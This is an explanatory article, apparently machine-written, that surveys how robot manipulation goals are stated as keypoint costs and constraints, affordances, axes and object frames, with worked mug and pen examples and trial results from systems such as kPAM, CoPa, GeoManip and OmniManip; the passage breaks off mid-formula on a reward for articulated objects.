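# Keypoint, affordance and object-centric representations for stating robot manipulation goals

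## Stating a task to a robot through points on objects

Robot manipulation means grasping, moving and using objects. One way to state a manipulation goal is to name a few points on the objects, such as the tip of a teapot's spout or the middle of a handle, and specify the geometric relations that must hold between them at the end. The robot's software then computes a motion that makes those relations true. In 2019 people chose the points and wrote the relations by hand. Since 2024 researchers have increasingly used vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text, including code, to do both.

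Hanging a coffee mug on a rack by its handle helps show how stating a task through points differs from the alternatives. The task succeeds if one of the rack's pegs runs through the handle and holds the mug up. Many end positions count as success, since the mug can hang near the tip of the peg or near its base, and can lean a little to either side. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a standard task for robot research, describes a goal in general as a set of acceptable end states. A good statement of the task picks out that set. Bad statements exclude acceptable end states or include unacceptable ones, and often do both.

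### One mug, four statements

A photograph of a mug on a rack can show a robot the goal, but it also specifies irrelevant details, such as the mug's colour, the afternoon light and the tea towel in the background. Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Sketch*, object that goal images overspecify the task and that a picture from one environment is hard to reuse in another. They instead let people draw the desired scene as a line sketch and leave out whatever does not matter. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, also note that somebody often has to do the task before they can take a goal photograph.

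A photograph of the goal contains more detail than the task needs, but it can still omit the part that matters. If the mug's body hides the peg from the camera, the mug may look the same whether it hangs by its handle or only leans against the rack. Batra and colleagues point out more generally that a goal image does not show where anything out of view should be, and that it is a poor way to specify that one object should be inside another.

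A target pose leaves out the colours and the tea towel. The pose of a rigid object is its position and orientation, which take three numbers each. Mathematicians write the set of all poses as SE(3), which is ℝ³ × SO(3), every location combined with every rotation. To give a mug a pose, one first attaches a coordinate system to it, called an object frame, with, say, the origin at the centre of the base, one axis pointing up through the opening and another pointing towards the handle. Points on the mug keep the same coordinates in this frame as the mug moves, and so do directions. The pose is the position and orientation of the frame in the room.

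The keypoint paper *kPAM* (Manuelli, Gao and colleagues, 2019) explains that the standard method for a single known object is to estimate its pose and move it to a target pose. But people usually mean their instructions for a category, such as mugs, rather than for an instance, such as one particular mug. A category-level goal is written once for a class of objects and is meant to hold for every instance. A target pose works poorly as a category-level goal because a smaller mug, placed at the pose that hung a larger one, can miss the peg with its handle. Even for the original mug, the six numbers of a pose specify too much, since they fix one tilt and one spot along the peg when many others would work.

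In reinforcement learning, a robot makes many attempts, receives a numerical score called the reward for what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that score. A reward of one if the mug hangs by its handle and zero otherwise matches the acceptable end states exactly, which neither the photograph nor the pose can do. But somebody has to write a program that decides whether the mug hangs, and it has to work for tall mugs, squat mugs and mugs with square handles. Manuelli and colleagues therefore argue that learning from reward doesn't remove the problem of varying shapes, because the reward function still has to handle it. A cruder reward is easier to write, but the robot can satisfy it without hanging the mug. For example, if the reward is for a mug that is high up and close to the rack, a mug balanced on top of the peg gets the full score. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the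 field, makes the same point more generally, saying that a reward steers the optimization but need not fully specify acceptable behaviour.

The task can now be stated as a relation in which the centre of the mug's handle must lie on the peg. This centre is a keypoint, a 3D point with a fixed meaning on an object. A keypoint need not lie on the object's surface. The handle's centre has to be in the hollow of the loop for the peg to pass through it, and Manuelli and colleagues also use the centre of a mug's open top, which is in mid-air. Every mug with a handle has a handle centre, whatever the mug's size, so the same statement works for all of them.

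The relation is easy to turn into arithmetic. Let h be the position of the handle's centre and q a chosen spot on the peg. Then the task requires

‖h − q‖ = 0,

that is, a distance of zero. This is a constraint, a condition that must hold, and the usual forms for one are g = 0 and f ≤ 0. With a tolerance of one centimetre, the same requirement becomes ‖h − q‖ − 1 cm ≤ 0. A cost is softer: it is a number that the robot should make as small as it can, such as ‖h − q‖². The distinction matters as soon as two wishes conflict, because a solver may trade one cost against another but may not trade away a constraint.

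Placing the centre of the mug's handle on the peg fixes only three of the six numbers in the mug's pose. The mug can still turn freely about that point, and at many angles the peg would have to pass through the ceramic. Manuelli and colleagues therefore added penalties that draw the centres of the mug's top and bottom towards set positions. A keypoint goal tends to start out too loose, whereas a pose tends to be too strict, so its author adds relations one at a time until the failures are gone. However many are added, these relations describe only geometry. They can all be satisfied by a mug full of coffee, or by one held in a gripper that squeezes hard enough to crack the handle.

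Batra and colleagues also discuss stating goals as predicates, which are statements such as "the plate is on the table" that are either true or false of a scene. A keypoint constraint is a predicate that also measures how far the scene is from satisfying it, and a numerical solver needs that measurement to compute which way to move.

Most people would tell a robot in words to hang up a mug. Language is convenient but vague. For example, Sundaresan and colleagues note that a request to put the utensils, the napkin and the plate on the table does not specify how the utensils should lie relative to the plate or whether the distances matter. Keypoint relations can be used together with such requests. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, a survey by Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes geometric constraints as a layer between the meaning of a task and the motion that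 carries it out, so a system can translate a sentence into relations before planning the motion. Keypoints can also be used with rewards. IKER, one of the systems in that survey, uses a VLM to write reward functions over keypoints, and a robot then learns from them by trial and error.

### Affordances

The full title of the 2019 paper includes the term "keypoint affordances". The word "affordance" is common throughout this literature and comes from psychology. Gibson used it in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, to mean what an environment offers an animal, whether helpful or harmful. A flat, rigid, extended surface offers support. If it is also knee-high, it offers a seat. Because a child's knees are lower than an adult's, the same bench may be a seat for one but not the other.

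Gibson held that an affordance is a fact about the environment and the animal together, and must be measured relative to the animal. To be graspable, for example, an object must have opposite surfaces that are closer together than the span of the hand, which is nearly a specification for a gripper. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, and a large object needs a handle. Gibson also held that people perceive an object's affordances directly, without first working out what kind of object it is. A stone can serve as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and a person can pick it up without first classifying it.

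Roboticists kept part of this idea. In their survey *Affordances in Robotic Tasks*, Ardón, Pairet and colleagues (2020) observe that roboticists care less about the psychologists' disputes than about whether a definition can be used in a working system. The field has no agreed meaning for the term, but Ardón and colleagues find a common core in the relation between an object, an action and the action's effect. In work on manipulation, "affordance" has mostly come to mean where and how a robot can act on an object. A mug's handle affords grasping, and its rim may too. This usage still reflects Gibson's remark about the stone, as does *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025), which describes the study of affordances as a shift from recognizing what objects are to inferring what actions they enable.

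Two parts of Gibson's idea usually got lost. One is direct perception, since robots detect affordances with trained models and store the results as explicit representations. The other, whose loss does more practical harm, is that an affordance depends on the hand as well as the object. In a typical dataset, people mark the graspable parts of objects in images or scans, and each mark is attached to the object alone, as if it held for any hand. Yaseen, Thill and Raja (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, object that such marks record what a human hand can do, whereas a gripper with two parallel jaws and a limited opening may reach only some of the same places. Gibson made the same point in 1979 with the example of the ten-inch cube.

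An affordance region is the part of an object where a given action can take place, such as the graspable part of a handle. Reducing it to one or more keypoints is easy. *AffordSim* (2026), a simulator and benchmark for manipulation, uses a model to mark every surface point of a mug that belongs to the "graspable handle", groups neighbouring points into clusters, and takes the centre of each cluster as a contact point. This gives one contact point for a mug and two for a dumbbell, one at each end. The right point still depends on its purpose, because a gripper has to close on the ceramic of the handle while a peg has to go through the hole. "The middle of the handle" can therefore mean two different places in a single task.

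### From a relation to a motion

Getting a robot to hang up a mug begins with choosing points on the mug. The choice depends on the task as much as on the object. Hanging the mug requires a point at the centre of the handle, while standing it upright on a shelf requires points at the centres of the base and the opening, and the handle can face any direction. Manuelli and colleagues require only that each point be well defined on every instance the robot might meet, so a goal defined by a handle point can't be used for a cup without a handle.

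Someone then writes the relations between the points. Many household jobs have several stages. *Physical AI* uses the example of an instruction to place a sealed sample container in a cabinet, keep it upright and close the door. The container's final position is a sub-goal constraint, which must hold at the end of a stage, while keeping it upright is a path constraint, which must hold throughout a stage.

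The relations refer to the centre of the handle, but a camera records only colours and distances, so a perception program has to locate that point on the mug and give its coordinates in the robot's frame of reference. The point must play the same role on this mug as on the mugs the goal was written for. A match between two such points is called a correspondence, and it can be hard to find, especially when the handle faces away from the camera.

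Once the coordinates are known, a solver searches numerically for a motion that satisfies the constraints and keeps the cost functions low, while the arm stays within reach and avoids collisions. The robot controls its end-effector, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm, rather than the mug. The solver therefore commonly relies on the rigid-grasp assumption, which is that a grasped object moves exactly as the gripper does. The points that define the task seldom determine a good grip, so a grasp planner separately chooses where to hold the object, based on the detailed shape of its surface.

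After the arm moves, a program should check the result, because mugs shift when the gripper closes on them and people take things out of a robot's hand. The program can insert the updated point positions into the constraints that defined the target and test whether those constraints are met.

In Manuelli and colleagues' system, people did the first two jobs and specialized software did the rest. The right-hand column of the table is based on *ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which pretrained models wrote the goal, and on some variants from the two years since.

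| Job | 2019 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the points | A person | Pretrained vision models propose candidates; a VLM selects among them |
| Write the relations | A person | A VLM, as program code |
| Find the points on the object at hand | Neural networks trained on images with hand-labelled points | Pretrained vision models, then a tracker that follows the points |
| Solve for a motion | A numerical solver and a grasp planner | A numerical solver and a grasp detector, or a policy trained on keypoint rewards |
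| Execute and check | The arm carries out the motion; the camera on its wrist cannot look at the object again after the grasp | Software keeps re-evaluating the relations and goes back a stage if one fails |

Choosing the points and finding them have partly merged into one step. In 2019, a person chose "handle centre" as a point for all mugs, and a detector learned to find it from labelled examples. A pretrained model can now pick a point directly on the mug in the camera image. This saves the labelling but loses the fixed definition that matched the point to its counterpart on the next mug. Developers now train models specifically for this task. The "signature capability" of *Embodied-R1.5* (2026), a pretrained model for robots, is pointing at places in an image. The solver has changed much less. In Huang and colleagues' system, it is still ordinary numerical optimization, and the VLM never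 computes coordinates itself.

A plain vision-language-action model (VLA) learns to turn images and an instruction directly into robot actions, without anyone choosing points or writing relations. It can therefore attempt tasks that nobody knows how to express in geometry, but a person has no written geometric goal to read and correct before the arm moves.

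## Writing a goal as costs and constraints on keypoints

Manuelli and colleagues state each task as a small optimization problem. Once the perception software has located the keypoints on an object, a solver looks for a single rigid motion that carries those points to where the task needs them. Call this motion T. It consists of a rotation R and a shift d, and it takes a point x to Rx + d. With p standing for the positions of all the keypoints, the problem is to

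minimize f(T; p) over T in SE(3), subject to g(T; p) = 0 and h(T; p) ≤ 0.

Here f is the cost, g contains the conditions that must hold exactly, and h contains the ones that set a limit. T is the only unknown. The keypoints enter as numbers, so a new mug changes the values in p but none of the formulas, and a goal written once can work for a whole category.

T describes the object's motion, which the robot has to reproduce with its gripper. Under the rigid-grasp assumption, if G is the gripper's pose when it closes on the mug, its final pose must be TG. The goal doesn't depend on G, so the grasp planner can choose a different place to hold the mug without changing the goal.

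### The terms

*Representing Unstructured Environments for Robotic Manipulation* (Gao, 2021), the doctoral thesis of one of kPAM's two lead authors, reports that a few kinds of costs and constraints covered every use the group had in mind.

The simplest term is the distance condition already used for the mug's handle, with Tpᵢ as the keypoint's position after the move and qᵢ as its target:

‖Tpᵢ − qᵢ‖ = 0.

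The squared distance, ‖Tpᵢ − qᵢ‖², is the corresponding cost.

Two keypoints also define a direction. For a mug, let v be the vector of length one that points from the bottom centre to the top centre, and let a be the direction in which v should point at the end, which is (0, 0, 1) for an upright mug. The axis-alignment cost is

(1 − ⟨a, Rv⟩)².

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which for two vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. The cost is therefore (1 − cos θ)², where θ is the mug's angle from upright. It is 0 for an upright mug, 1 for a mug on its side and 4 for an upside-down mug. Only the rotation appears in the formula, because shifting a mug doesn't change which way it points.

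A half-space constraint keeps a keypoint on one side of a plane:

⟨n, Tp⟩ ≤ b.

The normal n is a unit vector perpendicular to the plane, and b is the plane's position along n. The normal points out of the allowed region, so to keep the keypoints above a shelf 0.30 m off the floor, it has to point down. Then n = (0, 0, −1) and b = −0.30, which gives −z ≤ −0.30, or z ≥ 0.30. The sign is easy to get wrong. Using n = (0, 0, 1) and b = 0.30 instead gives z ≤ 0.30, which confines the keypoints to the space under the shelf.

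Manuelli and colleagues use this constraint to stop objects from penetrating the surface they stand on, but it applies only to the keypoints. If a mug lies on its side with its axis exactly at shelf height, its top-centre and bottom-centre keypoints both satisfy the constraint, even though half of the mug's body is inside the shelf.

The point-to-plane cost, (⟨n, Tp⟩ − b)², penalizes a keypoint's distance from a plane on either side. A mug whose base is 2 cm above the shelf satisfies the half-space constraint but has a point-to-plane cost of 0.02² = 0.0004. Flipping the signs of both n and b leaves this cost unchanged.

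Manuelli and colleagues also require that T stay within the robot's reach and avoid collisions. Gao's later work showed that keypoints alone are a poor basis for checking collisions.

### Standing a mug upright

Suppose a mug lies on its side on a table. Its detected bottom centre is at (0.40, 0.10, 0.04) and its detected top centre is at (0.50, 0.10, 0.04), in metres, with z pointing up. The mug is 10 cm tall, and its axis is v = (1, 0, 0). The robot has to stand it on the shelf at 0.30 m, with the bottom centre at (0.60, −0.20, 0.30). The bottom centre starts about 44 cm from its target. The inner product of v with the upright direction is initially 0, so the alignment cost is (1 − 0)² = 1.

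The rotation has to turn the x direction into the z direction. A quarter turn about the y-axis does this:

R(x, y, z) = (−z, y, x).

It sends (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1), as required. But it turns everything about the origin of the room's coordinates, so it also carries the bottom centre to (−0.04, 0.10, 0.40). The shift has to make up the difference between that point and the target:

d = (0.60, −0.20, 0.30) − (−0.04, 0.10, 0.40) = (0.64, −0.30, −0.10).

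Together, the rotation and the shift give

T(x, y, z) = (0.64 − z, y − 0.30, x − 0.10).

This T moves the bottom centre to its target, (0.60, −0.20, 0.30), and the top centre to (0.60, −0.20, 0.40), 10 cm directly above it. The axis points along (0, 0, 1), so the alignment cost is (1 − 1)² = 0.

Other motions also make both terms zero. Suppose the mug's handle sticks out to one side, with its centre at (0.45, 0.15, 0.04) before the move. T takes that point to (0.60, −0.15, 0.35). A further quarter turn of the upright mug about the vertical line through the centre of its base moves the handle's centre to (0.55, −0.20, 0.35). The top and bottom centres stay where they were, so both terms are still zero. The same holds for a turn through any other angle.

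Counting confirms that this is the only freedom left. A rigid motion has six free numbers. The target position removes three of them, one for each coordinate. Aligning the axis removes two, because it takes two numbers to specify a direction, just as latitude and longitude specify a place on the globe. That leaves 6 − 3 − 2 = 1, the rotation about the mug's own axis. (Alignment is a cost here, so it removes its two numbers only because the solver can bring it all the way to zero.)

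Manuelli and colleagues left this rotation free when their robot put mugs on a shelf. This gives the arm a choice of ways to reach the goal, and the perception software doesn't have to estimate an angle that it sometimes can't determine. In his course notes *Robotic Manipulation*, Tedrake (2020), kPAM's senior author, points out that a single estimated pose is not enough when an object has rotational symmetry. A mug seen from the side opposite its handle presents much the same difficulty, because the camera image doesn't show which way the handle faces. A goal written on the mug's top and bottom centres doesn't depend on the handle's direction.

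If the handle should face a particular way, the modeller can add a cost equal to the squared distance between the handle's centre and a target. This cost may compete with the alignment cost, which is very flat near upright. A 10° lean adds only about 0.0002, half as much as a keypoint 2 cm from its target. If the handle's target came from a mug with different proportions, a solver that weights both costs equally will often lean the mug a little to bring the handle closer. The modeller can prevent this by giving the alignment cost a larger weight or turning it into a constraint.

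### Three points amount to a pose

Exact targets for the bottom centre, the top centre and the handle's centre fix the mug's pose completely. Fixing the bottom centre removes three of the pose's six degrees of freedom. The mug can still rotate about that point, so its top centre can be anywhere on a sphere around it. Fixing the top centre removes two more, and the mug can then only spin about the line through both points, which moves the handle's centre in a circle. Fixing the handle's centre stops the spin and removes the last degree of freedom.

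The three points must not lie on one line. The centre of the mug's body, for instance, is on the axis and does not move when the mug spins, so fixing it instead of the handle's centre would leave the mug free to spin.

Manuelli and colleagues describe their formulation as a generalization of pose targets, because three or more keypoints can prescribe a full pose. But keypoint targets are equivalent to a pose target only if the object's keypoints are the same distances apart as the targets. If the top and bottom targets are 10 cm apart, no rigid motion can put both ends of an 8 cm mug on them. Treating the targets as exact constraints therefore leaves no solution for that mug, while treating them as costs allows a compromise, in which it matters a great deal which points end up off target.

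### The case against a target pose for a whole category

In Manuelli and colleagues' first example, a small mug misses the peg when given a larger mug's pose. As an illustration, suppose the larger mug is 10 cm tall, with the centre of its handle halfway up and 5 cm from its axis. For simplicity, suppose also that it hangs with its axis vertical and the centre of its handle on the peg, and that the origin of its object frame is in the middle of its body. If a mug half that size is given the same pose, the middle of its body is also 5 cm from the peg, but the centre of its handle is only 2.5 cm from its axis, which leaves it 2.5 cm short of the peg. The loop of such a small handle is perhaps a centimetre across, so the peg is well outside it.

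Keypoints alone don't solve this. Suppose the modeller takes target positions for the top, bottom and handle centres from the original mug and writes all three as squared-distance costs of equal weight. The small mug's keypoints can't all reach their targets, and the best compromise aligns the average of the keypoints with the average of the targets. This leaves the handle's centre 1.7 cm from the peg, so the mug misses again. Manuelli and colleagues instead make the handle's target an exact constraint and only the other two targets costs. The solver then has to put the handle's centre on the peg, and the whole size mismatch falls on the top and bottom of the mug, where it does no harm.

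In their other mug example, a mug stands on a table, and a larger copy placed at the same pose sinks into the tabletop. If the frame's origin is again in the middle of the body, a 10 cm mug has its origin 5 cm above the table. A 15 cm copy extends 7.5 cm below its origin, so the same pose puts its base 2.5 cm below the table's surface. The small mug's pose was physically possible, but no robot could carry out this one. A constraint that puts the bottom centre on the table works for both sizes.

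A sceptic might not give these two examples much weight, because both failures depend on where the frame's origin is.

Moving the origin to the handle's centre would let one pose target work for hanging mugs of every scale, and moving it to the base would do the same for standing them on a table. But this means choosing a keypoint for each task, and that point still has to be found on every new mug.

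Poses work less well for boots, because a boot differs from a shoe in more than scale. Pose estimators for a category generally fit a template to what the camera sees. When Manuelli and colleagues fitted a shoe template to a boot, allowing a rigid motion and an overall change of scale, different random seeds gave different alignments. Each was geometrically reasonable, but each would have led the robot to place the boot differently. A method that could also bend and stretch the template still failed to reproduce the boot. Marking keypoints on the template and transferring them to the boot does not help, because a bad fit puts some of them in the wrong place. kPAM therefore trains a network to detect the keypoints directly, without fitting a template.

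Gao adds that a continuous family of shapes can't cover differences in topology, such as whether a handle forms a closed loop. He says kPAM generalizes because, once the software has the keypoints, the rest of the pipeline can ignore the object's texture and most of its shape.

### Shoes, upright mugs and hung mugs

Manuelli and colleagues wrote goals for three tasks, using six keypoints on shoes and three on mugs.

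| Task | Constraints | Costs | Freedom left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put shoes on a rack | All six keypoints above the rack's surface | Four keypoints close to nominal targets; three points on the sole in contact with the surface | Practically none |
| Stand mugs on a shelf | Bottom centre at its target | Mug's axis aligned with the vertical | Rotation about the axis |
| Hang mugs by the handle | Handle's centre at a target on the peg | Top and bottom centres close to nominal targets | None |

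Only the shelf task leaves the robot much freedom. The hanging task sets targets for three non-collinear points and the shoe task for four, so both goals amount to a pose with some tolerance. They improve on an ordinary pose target mainly by adapting to new shapes. If a shoe is too long for its toe and heel to both meet their targets, the solver spreads the error between them while the contact cost keeps the sole against the rack.

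The hanging goal is also stricter than the task because it specifies a single point on the peg. A constraint on the distance from the handle's centre to the peg's axis would remove two degrees of freedom instead of three, letting the mug slide along the peg. Half-space constraints would keep it from sliding off the end.

None of these terms describes the route to the goal. A mug that travels straight to its final position could hit the peg from the side, so Manuelli and colleagues added an intermediate goal by hand, with the final pose shifted 10 cm away from the rack along the peg's direction. From there the gripper moves in a straight line. The robot's success at hanging mugs therefore depends partly on an instruction outside the optimization problem.

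### What the modeller has to get right

Manuelli and colleagues leave the choice of keypoints, costs and constraints to a person, whom they call the modeler, and compare the job to specifying a reward function. This is in slight tension with their criticism of reward functions, because kPAM also has to handle varying shapes. The keypoint detector does part of this, and the modeler does the rest by finding points that exist on every instance. For example, a soup mug with two handles has no single "handle centre", and the costs and constraints can't determine which handle to use.

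Keypoints reduce the modeller's work because the formulas are short and a person can check them. In the shelf task, someone who reads the two terms can see that the robot may turn the handle in any direction, and can add a term if that's unacceptable. This would be much harder to discover from the weights of a trained network. But a goal that is easy to read can still be incomplete, and the most obvious omission in kPAM is the rest of the object's body.

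*kPAM-SC* (Gao and Tedrake, 2021) keeps keypoints for stating the goal and adds a network that predicts an object's complete 3D shape from a camera image, so the planner can check the whole object for collisions. The test task was to put mugs upright in a box, with 50 trials per method. The software reported a successful plan that then led to a collision in 19 trials (38%) with a pose and a template, 9 (18%) with the original kPAM, and 1 (2%) with keypoints and the predicted shape.

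These figures support kPAM's case against poses, though they come from two of kPAM's authors and a single task. They also show that a plan can be unsafe even when its goal for three keypoints is correct. Gao and Tedrake considered approximating the object's full shape with the convex hull of its keypoints, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all, but rejected this because hanging a mug depends on the hole in its handle.

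The extra geometry made the planning problem harder to solve. Gao and Tedrake's planner failed in 9 of 50 box trials, 10 of 50 mug-hanging trials and 12 of 50 shoe-shelving trials. They explain that such a solver can get stuck at a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. They consider these failures much less dangerous than overconfidence because the robot doesn't move when planning fails.

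Some tasks can't be expressed with any choice of costs and constraints, because the unknown is a single rigid motion, T. Manuelli and colleagues acknowledge that one T can't describe folding a towel, whose parts move differently, or turning an object over between the fingers.

The formulation also treats the grasped object and its surroundings differently. The mug has keypoints, but the peg is only a target position, which Manuelli and colleagues could write down because they had fixed the rack in a known place. If someone moves the rack, the numbers in the goal are wrong until a separate program estimates its new position. Huang and colleagues later removed this difference by writing costs as Python functions of keypoints anywhere in the scene, so a goal can relate a point on the mug directly to a point on the rack.

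## Axes, parts and object frames as the terms of a goal

Some tasks are awkward to state as point positions, even when the points can be on any object in the scene. Examples include laying a knife across a carrot, turning a door about its hinge and putting a pen into a holder. Several research groups have therefore added lines, planes, coordinate frames and hinges to the terms a goal can use.

### A pen and a holder

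Suppose the robot first has to hold the pen upright, with its tip 2 cm above the centre of the holder's opening. That centre, c, is at (0.60, 0, 0.10) in metres, and the pen is 15 cm long.

With points only, the modeller can choose the pen's tip and tail end as keypoints and set their targets to (0.60, 0, 0.12) and (0.60, 0, 0.27). The three coordinates of each target give six conditions in total. Only five of them restrict the pen's pose, because the pen can still spin about its own axis. The sixth can be met only if the pen is 15 cm long.

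A 20 cm pen can't meet all six. If they are equally weighted squared-distance penalties, the solver centres the pen on the midpoint between the two targets, at a height of 19.5 cm. The tip is then at 9.5 cm, half a centimetre below the rim, so an arm that brings the pen in from the side at that height will knock it against the holder.

The alternative is to use the pen's axis and the plane of the opening. Let t be the tip, u the unit vector from the tail end to the tip, and n the normal of the opening plane, pointing up out of the holder. The goal is

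Tt = c + 0.02n and Ru = −n.

As with the upright mug, these five conditions leave only the spin free. The goal doesn't include the pen's length, so it also works for the 20 cm pen. It still works after someone moves or tilts the holder, as long as the perception software measures c and n again.

Keypoints alone are enough to state this goal. Two keypoints give the direction u, as they did for the mug's axis, and a goal that used them this way would also work for the longer pen. The first version failed on that pen because it gave the tail end a fixed target. An axis is still useful because software can fit it to all the visible points of the pen, whereas the tail end may be hidden inside the gripper. But a fitted line has no front or back, so the goal still needs the tip to rule out an upside-down pen.

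To lower the pen, the modeller can add ⟨n, Tt − c⟩ ≤ −0.05, which requires the tip to be at least 5 cm below the opening plane. Once the tip is inside, the alignment condition is no longer needed, since a pen leaning against the rim is still in the holder.

### Parts as lines and surfaces

*CoPa* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM, OpenAI's GPT-4V, to choose the parts and the relations. It takes an instruction and a scene image with depth. Segmentation software divides the image into numbered regions, and GPT-4V picks the relevant objects and then, in a close-up, the relevant parts. A long, thin part becomes a vector, and any other part becomes a surface with a centre and a normal. The software draws these on the image, and GPT-4V outputs the relations that must hold, using a prepared set of descriptions. A solver then computes the motion.

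One of these relations fits the pen well: two vectors lie on the same line and point in opposite directions. In the pen's notation, its cost is

‖Ru × n‖ + ‖(Tt − c) × n‖ + ‖Ru + n‖.

The cross product (×) of two vectors is zero when they are parallel. The first term therefore makes the pen parallel to the normal, the second puts its tip on the line through the centre of the opening, and the third makes it point down. Together they remove four degrees of freedom, and a condition on the tip's height removes a fifth. CoPa's cost for making a vector perpendicular to the table is only ‖Ru × n‖, where n is the table's normal, so the cost is zero whether the pen points up or down.

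CoPa succeeded in 63 of 100 trials on ten real tasks. VoxPoser, an earlier system that uses language models to mark out good and bad regions of space for the gripper, succeeded in 18. Huang, Lin and colleagues also tested a version of CoPa in which GPT-4V wrote the gripper's target poses directly as numbers, and it succeeded in 37. CoPa and this version did equally well on four of the tasks, such as finding scissors or putting glasses on a shelf. On the other six, including pouring water and putting a flower in a vase, using geometric constraints raised the successes from 9 in 60 to 35 in 60. This is good evidence that GPT-4V was better at naming geometric relations than at estimating coordinates. CoPa succeeded in only three of ten trials each at pouring water and hammering a nail.

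*GeoManip* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the prepared relations with code. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, divides the task into stages and describes each constraint in words, for example that the plane of a knife's blade must be perpendicular to a cucumber's axis. It labels each constraint as a sub-goal or path constraint. To find a part, it picks the best region from a segmentation and, if necessary, writes code to trim that region, for example to the rim of a cup. It then writes a cost function over the part's 3D points.

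These functions usually take an object's axis to be the direction in which its points spread out most, and a surface's normal to be the direction in which its points spread out least. For squat objects such as bowls, the prompt tells the VLM to use the direction of least spread as the axis. A pen holder may need either rule, depending on its proportions, and with the wrong one the robot would try to insert the pen sideways. If the points cover the side of a cylinder evenly, they spread out most along the axis only when the height is more than about 1.2 times the diameter.

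Generated code can also contain ordinary programming errors. One example in GeoManip's prompt is supposed to keep a knife blade parallel to the table, but it computes both directions from the table's points. The two directions are therefore identical and the cost is 5 wherever the knife is, so the solver cannot use it to align the blade.

In simulation, GeoManip succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, while ReKep, which uses constraints on keypoints, succeeded in 4. Half of this lead came from opening a fridge, where GeoManip succeeded in four of five trials and ReKep in none. GeoManip put a pen in a holder in four of five trials and ReKep in three, a difference too small to show that axes helped. In Tang and colleagues' 40 trials on a real robot, GeoManip succeeded in 26 and OpenVLA, a VLA that they had fine-tuned on 30 demonstrations per task, succeeded in 6.

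### A frame for the whole object

CoPa and GeoManip work from parts visible to the camera, and GeoManip prompts the VLM to avoid hidden ones such as an object's back or bottom. *OmniManip* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a coordinate frame to the whole object. From a single view, one model generates a complete 3D mesh and another estimates the object's pose in a canonical frame, an object frame aligned with how the object is used. A point in this frame can be on the far side of the object or in mid-air.

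OmniManip describes each object's role by an interaction point and an interaction direction. A VLM chooses the point. The candidate directions are the main axes of the object's frame. The VLM describes these axes, and a language model ranks them by relevance to the task. The goal specifies a distance between the two objects' points and an angle between their directions. For the pen and holder, the points would be the pen's tip and the centre of the holder's opening, and the directions would be the pen's axis and the normal of the opening. As the arm moves, a tracker updates both objects' poses, so the software can still locate a point that has gone out of sight.

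Pan and colleagues tested the effect of viewpoint by having a robot put a battery in a recycling container. With the camera looking straight down, OmniManip and ReKep each succeeded in seven of ten trials. With a frontal view, OmniManip again succeeded seven times, but ReKep never succeeded. ReKep takes its candidate points from visible surfaces, but the target was in mid-air.

Across six tasks with rigid objects, OmniManip succeeded in 41 of 60 trials, compared with 27 for ReKep, 18 for CoPa and 9 for VoxPoser. OmniManip also checks its plans by rendering an image of the planned interaction and asking the VLM whether it looks right. Without this check, it succeeded in 31 trials, only four more than ReKep. Most of its lead over ReKep seems to come from checking the plan, and relatively little from the canonical frame.

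Results were similar in the pen trials, where OmniManip succeeded in seven of ten attempts with the check and five without it. CoPa succeeded in four, ReKep in three and VoxPoser in none.

Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. CoPa succeeded at putting a flower in a vase in seven of ten trials in its own paper, but four of ten in OmniManip's. The objects, cameras and VLMs differed, and researchers may also tune their own system more than a competitor's.

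### Surface normals for a grasp

A poor grasp can make the next step of a task impossible. *ManiSkillFormer* (Yu, Dabhi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with geometric contracts. A contract lists the keypoints a skill needs, describes in words where each one is, and limits the directions the surface there may face.

A robot can pick up a cup by gripping the rim from above or the body from the side. If it then has to pour, a grip on the rim would make the arm collide with itself as it rotates the cup. The contract for pouring therefore specifies two opposite points on the body with horizontal surface normals, which rules out the rim.

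GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, writes the contracts and finds the requested points in camera images. Other software converts the points to 3D and discards any on surfaces that face the wrong way. People still define the available skills and the stages of each motion.

ManiSkillFormer succeeded in 121 of 136 pick-and-place trials. MOKA, in which a VLM chooses points from marks on an image, succeeded in 71. π0, a VLA with 50 demonstrations per object category, succeeded in 62. ManiSkillFormer without contracts succeeded in 106, so its other components account for much of the lead over MOKA and π0. With pens, the full system succeeded in 15 of 17 trials and the version without contracts in 12.

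The version without contracts did slightly better with tools, succeeding in 16 of 17 trials, compared with 14 for the version with them. Surface normals don't describe friction or weight. Yu and colleagues explain that the contract for an Allen key specified the middle of its slippery handle, and the robot dropped it. The version without contracts happened to choose points at the handle's edge, which gave a firmer grip.

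The benefit was clearer when one action affected the next. When the model wrote the contract for each action without considering the later ones, successful pours fell from 14 to 10 of 17, and successful unscrewings from 13 to 9 of 17.

### Hinges and slides

A drawer or a door can move in only one way, so its goal can be a single number. An analytic concept is a parametric model of such an object. Some of its parameters are fixed, such as the position of a hinge's axis or the direction of a drawer's slide. Others describe the current state, such as the door's angle or how far out the drawer is. The goal is a change in state, such as moving the drawer 20 cm.

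Without such a model, the goal takes more work to write. GeoManip's cost function for opening a door rotates every recorded point of the door's surface about the hinge and sums the distances between the rotated points and the current ones. A separate path constraint keeps the handle at a fixed distance from the hinge.

*Explicit Kinematic Guidance from Analytic Concepts for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces SAGE, which uses these models to train a VLA. A VLM identifies the object and assembles a model of it from a library of parts, and a neural network estimates the parameters from images. During training, SAGE penalizes movements that don't follow the hinge or slide. When it trains by reinforcement learning, it also rewards progress. If s is the change in state so far and s* is the required change, the progress reward is

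exp(−(s − s*)²/σ),

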